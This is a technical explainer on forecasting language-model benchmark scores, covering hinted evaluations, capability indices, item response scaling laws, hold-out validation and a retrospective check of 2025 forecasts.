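The largest Delphi model used 10^23 FLOP and scores 25.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With logit mixing, a law fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP predicted this score to within 3 points. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points.

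The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, which had the correct solution in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine sets of small models, and the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from a set of models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. All nine forecasts concern the same large model, so the results are far from independent.

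The original Delphi series had only one model at most compute budgets, so the researchers trained more until they had three random seeds for every budget below 10^23 FLOP. The average error was 3.3 points with the extra runs, compared with 10.2 points with a single seed at each budget. Hints reduce the noise from questions that are too hard, but a model that had an unlucky training run still scores lower even with hints.

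Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but they only help a weak model if it can use the hint. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% even when truncation gave them the entire solution up to the answer. For extrapolations beyond a tenfold increase in compute, forecasts were too low with masking alone and too high with truncation alone. Averaging the two worked well here, but the errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

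They also tested four families of released Qwen and Gemma models on AIME and HLE. Across these and Delphi, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The averaged forecast came closer to the largest model's score than the standard sigmoid did in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the Qwen2.5 failure mentioned earlier, the standard sigmoid predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast from the same two smaller models missed by 3.0 points. The standard sigmoid is a fairly weak baseline because it had no prior on its slope, and a sensible prior would probably have prevented such a large error on Qwen2.5.

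Hints can also help rank weak models. One hinted attempt per problem ranked the same seven models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on HLE. On AIME, the ranking was most accurate when the hint contained 70% of the solution, while on HLE it kept improving until the hint contained the full solution.

### What a hint has to do

A good hint has to help the more capable model more, not just make the test easier. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that gives the correct answer with probability H. A model whose accuracy without the hint is a then scores H + (1 − H)a. Scores rise smoothly with H, as they should, but two models that both start at zero have identical scores at every hint level. The researchers prove that a hint adds no information to a forecast if the hinted score depends only on H and the score without the hint.

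Pass@k meets this condition, and van Adrichem and colleagues tried it as a hint by setting H to the base-2 logarithm of k. This hint generally beat the standard sigmoid but did worse than the average of masking and truncation.

Logit mixing can help weaker models more than stronger ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at medium hint levels. A weak model often gives similar logits to many candidates for the next word, so the teacher's logits easily determine which word the mixture favours. When the two models' predictions differed at H = 1, the mixture favoured the teacher's word 51% of the time for the smallest model and 37% for one with 14 times as many parameters. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the model's reduced the error in forecasting the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 points to 4.8. The researchers chose this fix after seeing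 the problem, so it needs testing on other families.

The assumption of a constant trade between hints and scale is only approximately true. For masking, the single law missed the measured accuracies by 3.1 points on average, compared with 1.8 for curves fitted separately to each model and hint level. For truncation, the errors were 3.3 and 1.6 points. For logit mixing, both errors were 1.7 points. Delphi's largest departures from the law under masking and truncation were near the floor, where the forecaster needs the law to hold.

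Few model families are suitable for testing the method. Of the five in the study, only Delphi is a series trained on one recipe for this purpose. Within each of the others, models of different sizes may also differ in ways unrelated to scale.

Hints also require correct solutions. For HLE, the researchers generated the solutions with GPT-5.5 and used only 176 of the 2,500 questions, partly because each one needed a correct solution. The HLE results therefore apply to questions that an existing model could solve. If nobody has solved a task, there is no solution to reveal. A safety team could write its own solutions to a set of cyberattack tasks, but this takes expert time, and the hint might make the most dangerous step trivial.

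### Harder questions for strong models

When models score near the ceiling, a forecaster needs harder questions and has to decide how widely to spread their difficulty. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty are sensitive to a narrow range of ability, while spreading the difficulty widely covers more of the range but leaves few questions at any one level.

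A benchmark should have a wide spread of difficulties when nobody knows how good the next models will be. Suppose a model solves an open-ended question with probability p = s(ability − difficulty). Each question provides p(1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. If 400 questions all have the same difficulty, they provide 100 units for a model exactly at that level but only 7 for a model four units above it. If their difficulties are spread evenly over a range of twelve units, they provide 33 units for a model in the middle of the range and 29 for a model four units above the middle.

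Adding questions also changes what a score means. Suppose the developers of the invented benchmark add 400 questions with a midpoint of 10^29 FLOP to the original 400. As compute increases, accuracy on the combined test climbs to about 60%, rises slowly for a while, and then climbs again. Reaching 80% takes about 270 times as much compute as it did on the original test, so the 80% threshold needs a new justification. A single sigmoid also no longer fits. Keeping the two sets of questions separate avoids both problems, but then the forecaster needs a way to compare them.

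### Many benchmarks on one scale

Models improve so quickly, Epoch AI points out, that they spend only a short time in the middle of any one benchmark's curve. Its solution is to combine benchmarks of different difficulty, so that a model at the floor of one may be in the middle of another. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They describe every score with

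score = s(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the same sigmoid as at the start, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, but the fit now has to estimate the quantity on the horizontal axis.

Scores from models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose a model scores 95% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and both have a slope of 1. Its capability is 2.9 units above the difficulty of the old benchmark and 1.4 units below that of the new one, so the new benchmark is 4.3 units harder. A model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale. In practice, the fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

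The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and fitted them by least squares with a small penalty. The current index uses 41 benchmarks and Bayesian estimation. Its scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI has changed the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

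In the original units, the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A benchmark is forecast to reach a threshold score q when this trend reaches C* = D + ln(q/(1 − q))/α, the capability at which the benchmark's curve equals q. The trend comes from all the benchmarks, so it doesn't end when one of them saturates.

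The difficulty D still has to be estimated from scores on the benchmark in question, so floor effects still affect it. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the scores on them are on the flat part of the curve. At 0.55 units a year, an overestimate of 0.3 units would delay the forecast crossing by more than six months. Scores from a few models in the middle of the new benchmark's curve would improve the estimate of D far more than another hundred scores on old benchmarks.

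A single number can't describe every skill either. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. The fit explained 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but it had been fitted to those same scores. Performance on a specialised capability such as cyberattacks could be far from what the general trend predicts.

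### Item response scaling laws

The index treats each benchmark as one item and uses only its average score. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, work with individual questions. If a model has ability θ, and a question has difficulty δ and slope d, the chance of a correct answer is s(d(θ − δ)). They also found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Expected accuracy on a benchmark of N questions is therefore

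(1/N) Σ s(d_j(a · log C + c − δ_j)),

where C is now training compute and the sum runs over the questions. The values of a and c belong to the type of model, while d_j and δ_j belong to the questions. Because the questions' difficulties are known individually, the benchmark's curve doesn't have to be logistic and can have several steps.

Their preferred version uses the probability that a model gives to the correct option instead of right and wrong answers. It treats each probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with its average on the question's curve. In simulations, two models were enough to estimate the difficulties of 100 questions when all questions had the same slope. Right and wrong answers required at least 64 models for similar accuracy. However, the simulated probabilities had very little noise and no systematic errors.

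Truong and colleagues tested their method on real models, using 6,612 saved versions of models with up to one billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of data. They used five mixtures to estimate the questions' difficulties. For the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks. They report this as a 99.9% reduction, but using 500 of 37,682 questions is a 98.7% reduction. The method then predicted which mixtures would give the best accuracy at one billion parameters.

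On four benchmarks, the method ranked the mixtures more accurately than the alternatives, including a two-step fit. On ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and MMLU, it did about as well as a two-step fit that used the probability of the correct option. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend, which Truong and colleagues blame on the lack of variety in those benchmarks' questions. These results are about ranking mixtures, so they don't show how accurately the method would predict when a model crosses 80%.

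Ability estimated from easy questions also predicted results on hard ones. For example, scores on ARC Easy gave a good forecast of how accuracy on ARC Challenge would rise with compute. But the method relied on difficulties for the hard questions that had already been estimated from other models' answers. If every existing model fails a question, those answers give only a lower bound on its difficulty, which limits the method's use for forecasting from the floor. A preliminary test on repeated sampling also excluded the hardest questions. Truong and colleagues estimated pass@k from 50 attempts per question more accurately than the usual calculation did in nearly all cases, but only after leaving out questions with extremely low success rates.

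### Does the assumed curve create the scale?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models but can't reliably show how far apart they are. On a logistic curve, raising a score from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as raising it from 88% to 95%. If scores rose linearly with capability, the first gain would be about three times as large as the second. The distances therefore depend on the choice of curve, and the method also assumes the curve has the same shape for every benchmark.

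Changes in the benchmarks could then look like changes in the models. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of progress almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Lewis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around then, and that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Steeper tests aimed at the newest models' strengths could produce some of the apparent acceleration, though Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

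Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The data provide only limited support for this. When Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the sigmoid, and the two predicted left-out scores about equally well. The choice of curve is therefore mostly a convention. But Lewis accepts that another reasonable curve would change the details more than the overall picture, and that the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order.

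Forecasters convert scores into capabilities and back with the same curve, so much of the distortion from unequal distances cancels out for scores within the observed range. It doesn't cancel when they extrapolate towards the ceiling. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and capability grows by 0.55 units a year. The logistic curve reaches 95% in 2.7 years, while a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint reaches it in 1.6 years, and a forecaster can report both dates.

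### Spending a fixed budget

At the ceiling, adding harder questions is usually the best use of resources. More runs or seeds of models that already score 99% add little information. If the ceiling itself is uncertain, checking the answer key should come first.

The choice at the floor is less obvious. The table shows how several options would affect the forecast for the invented benchmark. The forecasts include between-model scatter equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in compute. For extra runs and seeds, the table assumes that two-thirds of the noise from question sampling is randomness in the answers, as in Miller's example. The hint is again equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute.

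| Purchase | Extra cost | Standard error of the 80% crossing | As a factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 1.44 | 27 |
| Four runs of the test instead of one | 4,800 answers | 1.13 | 14 |
| 1,600 questions instead of 400 | 4,800 answers and 1,200 new questions | 0.94 | 9 |
| Three more seeds of every model | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.96 | 9 |
| One model at 10^25.5 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.69 | 5 |
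| One hinted run of the test | 1,600 answers and 400 solutions | 0.48 | 3 |
| One model at 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Hinted run and three more seeds | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, answers and solutions | 0.26 | 1.8 |

(The larger standard errors are only rough, because the delta method works badly when the slope is so uncertain.)

For the same number of answers, adding new questions gives a better measurement than running the model more times on the existing ones. More runs are the better choice when new questions take a lot of work to write and the model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

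If the developers can spend about 3 × 10^25 FLOP on training, one new model partway up the curve helps more than three new seeds of each old one, because most of the seeds would go to models that provide almost no information about the slope. Hints reverse this by making the small models informative, which leaves scatter as the main source of error. Combining hints with extra seeds gives a better forecast than training a model at 10^26 FLOP, for about a third of the compute. Extra seeds take even less compute for the smallest models in a long series. Three models at 10^20 FLOP use 0.3% as much as one at 10^23.

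The hinted rows depend on the hint leaving the slope unchanged, and a wrong slope would add an error that the table doesn't include. Testing an intermediate model on the original benchmark avoids this assumption, but the one at 10^26 FLOP would already score 62.5%. If the benchmark measures a dangerous capability, the developers would have to build a model with much of that capability to find out when the next model will cross the threshold.

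## Testing the forecast on models left out of the fit

A forecaster can test a method before the real crossing happens by hiding some of the existing models, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden scores. The hidden models should be the largest or the latest ones, because the real forecast also concerns models beyond the end of the data. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off in compute, or in release date if the forecast is a date, and hide every model above it.
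2. Make all the choices behind the forecast again, using only the models below the cut-off. These include the floor, the ceiling, the shape of the curve and any rule for dropping models.
3. Predict each hidden score and give an interval for it.
4. Record the error, the distance beyond the cut-off, and whether the interval contained the score.
5. Lower the cut-off and repeat until almost no informative models remain in the fit.

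Suppose the developers of the invented benchmark later train models at 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and every model scores exactly what the true curve predicts. The forecast for the 80% crossing gets worse as the largest models leave the fit:

| Largest model in the fit (FLOP) | Standard error of the crossing (orders of magnitude) | As a factor of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 10^26 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
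| 10^25 | 1.26 | 18 |
| 10^24 | 14 | no information |

The third row shows the case of a forecaster who has only the original four models. The only possible test on that benchmark is to hide the model at 10^25 FLOP, but the other three scores contain almost no information about the curve. It makes more sense to test the method on an older benchmark where scores have already risen, hiding enough models that the remaining data is as uninformative as the data on the new benchmark.

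The interval in step 3 has to account for every source of variation in a single score. With five models in the fit, the 95% interval for expected accuracy at 10^27 FLOP runs from 83% to 95% if question-sampling noise is the only source of error. Adding between-model scatter equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in compute widens it to about 58% to 99%. If a forecaster checks hidden scores against the narrower interval, many will fall outside it because of this scatter, even if the curve has the right shape.

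### Random hold-outs and high R-squared values

Many researchers hold out a random selection of the data instead of the largest models, which mostly tests how well a curve interpolates between models. If the model at 10^25 FLOP is held out and the other five invented models are in the fit, the 95% interval for its expected accuracy is 30% to 40%. If only the three smaller models are in the fit, as they would be in a forecast, the interval runs from the floor to the ceiling.

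R² is even less useful. One of the earlier curves for the four invented models had a slope of 4 instead of 2. Its R² is 0.97 if the models score what the true curve predicts, yet it underestimates the compute needed to score 80% by a factor of nearly six. One model scores 34% and the other three score about 25%, so any curve that passes through the 34% score explains most of the variation.

Checking the intervals takes many forecasts. If a method's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, they will still contain at least 18 of 20 independent outcomes about a fifth of the time. Hidden scores on one benchmark aren't independent, since a slope that is too steep makes all the predictions too high. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. The earlier four-model interval of 28% to 97% for accuracy at 10^26 FLOP would contain almost any result.

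A forecaster who tries several curves on the hidden models and keeps the best one needs more models for the final test. For this reason, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) split their models by size in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 to 134 million for validation, and kept models with 268 million for the test. One simplification of the law slightly improved the test result but made the validation result worse, so judging it on a single hidden set could have been misleading.

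They also found that badly trained small models can cause a forecast to fail. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at each model size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were the most sensitive to the settings. The study concerns loss, not accuracy, but uneven tuning would also add scatter to a benchmark curve, mostly among the models nearest the floor.

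### Tasks that have not taken off yet

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the pretraining loss, on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or improved along a curve that is hard to extrapolate, such as a sigmoid. They call tasks in this last group "breakthrough" tasks.

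The 39% is therefore not a success rate for sigmoid forecasts. A sigmoid might describe a breakthrough task very well once some models are partway up the curve. But while all the models are at the floor, a forecaster can't tell a breakthrough task from one with no trend, and fitting a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% assumes that accuracy will eventually rise. A hold-out test doesn't help if the hidden models are at the floor as well, because a forecast that no model will ever improve would pass it.

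A task can also change class when the experiment changes. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them are examples of tasks that behaved differently in the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster who uses evidence from an older benchmark should therefore check that the question format and the range of models are similar.

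### Moving the compute cut-off

Krajewski and colleagues compared laws that predict accuracy directly from compute with two-step laws that predict the loss first. Their simplest direct law is

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where C is training compute, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants to fit. (If x is the logarithm of compute, this is the Gompertz curve. A here is not the ceiling, which the law sets at 100%.) They estimated the guessing rates by training ten very small models and averaging their scores. A second direct law, the "broken" power law, has six parameters and lets the trend bend once. The two-step laws convert loss to accuracy with either a straight line or a logistic curve.

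They fitted each law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The averages across benchmarks were:

| Law | R² on the smaller runs | Error on the larger runs (points) | Error relative to actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple | 0.986 | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Direct, broken power law | 0.993 | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line | 0.943 | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-step, logistic | 0.974 | 4.7 | 6.4% |

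The broken power law fitted the smaller runs best but predicted the larger ones less accurately than the simple law. The difference is small, though. In a separate comparison on twelve benchmarks, the broken law had an average error of 2.5 points and the simple law 2.0, and each was more accurate on six. Both had their largest errors on GSM8K, 8.1 points for the broken law and 5.6 for the simple one.

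Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of the two-step laws to mistakes in the first step that grow in the second. They add that these laws often fit the smaller runs better than the direct laws do, but the averages in the table show the opposite. The larger errors may therefore come partly from the two-step laws' worse fit to the smaller runs.

They then moved the cut-off, starting from 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and counted a forecast as a success if its relative error was below 10%. They fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures to find the cut-off at which each law had an even chance of success. The simple law needed the least compute in the fit, the broken law slightly more, and the two-step laws much more.

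The 10% criterion is strict near the floor and lenient higher up, allowing an error of half a point at 5% accuracy but 8 points at 80%. On the invented benchmark, an 8-point error at the 80% threshold corresponds to a factor of about two in compute. Raising the cut-off also both adds informative models to the fit and brings the fit closer to the models it has to predict. Separate results for runs at, say, three times and thirty times the cut-off would show which of these matters more. Because the study concentrates on average errors, it doesn't test whether any stated interval would have contained the outcomes.

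### Predicting the next generation of models

A safety team may care most about the best model someone could build with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to the upper edge of the scores instead of the middle. For each level of pretraining compute, their curve estimates the score that 98% of models do not exceed after further training.

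They divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), the share of later models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary moved on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On these two, too many later models scored above the earliest curve, so forecasts of a crossing from that curve would have been too late.

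Accuracy to within two percentage points is a weak guarantee here, because the curve should have only 2% of models above it and the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. A curve drawn at 100% accuracy for every level of compute would also pass, since no models would be above it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the pinball loss. For this boundary, the loss is 0.98 for each point by which a model exceeds the curve and 0.02 for each point by which it falls short, so a curve that is much too high adds a small loss for nearly every model. The sigmoid's average loss on later models was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute, and a more flexible curve did no better than the sigmoid.

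These tests don't show that the curves extrapolate to larger models, because Zhang and colleagues tested only levels of compute that both periods covered. The later models were also often closely related to the earlier ones. More than 600 of the models in the four periods were versions of a single base model, Llama 3 8B, and all have the same x.

A further test used about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The leaderboard curves generally stayed above the best of these scores, except on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mainly among models with a lot of compute. However, boundaries that stay stable for a quarter can move a long way over several years. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in the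 data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks. Some of this rise may come from training models of the same size on more data, which takes more compute and so would not shift the compute-based curve.

### Scoring a forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in February 2025 that are now old enough to check. They had first tested six methods on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The final comparison included only frontier models, meaning those that scored at least as well as every earlier model (or, for methods that used compute, every model with less compute).

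A single sigmoid from release date to benchmark score had a typical error of 12.5 points. Predicting the user-vote rating first reduced this to 9.5 points, and predicting a summary of each model's benchmark scores first reduced it to 8.2. The largest error, 19.7 points, came from predicting the rating from training compute and then the score from the rating. Pimpale and colleagues used the method that predicts the rating from release date because nearly all frontier models had a rating.

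These tests were easier than the real task in some ways. Some test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts extended almost a year ahead. Most of the benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, tested knowledge and reasoning rather than an AI agent's use of software tools. The tests also measured errors but not whether the intervals contained the actual scores as often as they should.

The results come from Epoch AI's review of a separate survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The table shows the main forecasts and the best scores at the end of the year.

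| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Curve forecast for January 2026 | Median human forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 with o3) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | none | 40% | 40.7% |

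The forecast was 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. SWE-bench Verified was at most three or four months behind the forecast curve, and Cybench was at least six months ahead of it. Both forecasts were more accurate than predicting no change, which would have missed Cybench by 47 points and SWE-bench Verified by 9 or 26, depending on whether the starting score included o3.

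A fair comparison has to use similar scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and instructions, and it can change the model's score substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built and 62.2% with the best public one. The 87% and 66% in the table are their forecasts for the best available scaffolds, so we can compare them with the best reported scores. Testing their forecasts for simple scaffolds, 54% and 55%, would require running models from the end of 2025 with the original scaffold.

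The RE-Bench comparison is less fair. The curve forecast was based on agents that METR had made little effort to optimise, and the result of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The estimated maximum for each task ranges from 1.25 to 2.53, so the average maximum for five tasks could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are missing. Part of the difference between 0.73 and 1.13 could therefore come from the choice of tasks.

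Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90%. They expected SWE-bench Verified to do so around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and Cybench around December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Neither benchmark had reached 90% by the end of 2025, where Epoch AI's review stops. This is consistent with both forecasts and rules out only the first three months of the SWE-bench interval.

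The SWE-bench date is hard to check even with later results. OpenAI's audit of the test suggests a ceiling of roughly 84% to 90%, so 90% may be out of reach on the original version, and a score on a corrected version would belong to a different curve. In a review that used earlier error estimates of 5% to 10%, Epoch AI concluded that faulty questions are unlikely to explain why scores stopped near 80%. Epoch AI also reports that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, which suggests that 84% is too low for the ceiling.

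Pimpale and colleagues expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026. A score of 1.13 apparently passed that threshold about a year earlier. The date was within their 95% interval, but the interval was easy to hit because it spanned nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

The human forecasters made almost the same errors as the curve on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and were much closer than the curve on RE-Bench. Some who gave high SWE-bench forecasts argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks that many forecasters didn't extrapolate the trend and overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores on a test of hacking skills. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid AI progress, so other groups might have done worse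 or better. Still, these results provide no evidence that fitting a sigmoid beats the median of several hundred informed guesses.

### A checklist for someone else's fit

The number of informative models is the first thing to check, because good answers to the other questions can't make up for a fit that depends on one or two models. The last column applies the checklist to the forecast that SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026.

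| Question | Warning signs | SWE-bench Verified forecast |
|---|---|---|
| How many informative models are in the fit? | The forecaster reports only the total number of models, or most scores are near the floor or ceiling. | Several scores were well above the floor, but they came from different scaffolds. |
| Where do the floor and ceiling come from? | They are software defaults, or nobody has checked the answer key. | The forecasters assumed 0% and 100%. The real ceiling may be below the threshold. |
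| Which shapes did the forecaster try? | There is only one, and the argument for it is a high R². | They used a logistic curve on top of a straight-line trend in ratings. |
| What does the interval cover? | It describes accuracy instead of the crossing, or leaves out scatter between models. | It was a bootstrap interval for the crossing date, but it left out uncertainty about the shape and the ceiling. |
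| How did the method do on hidden models? | The hidden models were random, or closer to the fitted ones than the forecast is. | The typical error was 9.5 points on later models, but on other benchmarks and over shorter periods. There was no coverage test. |
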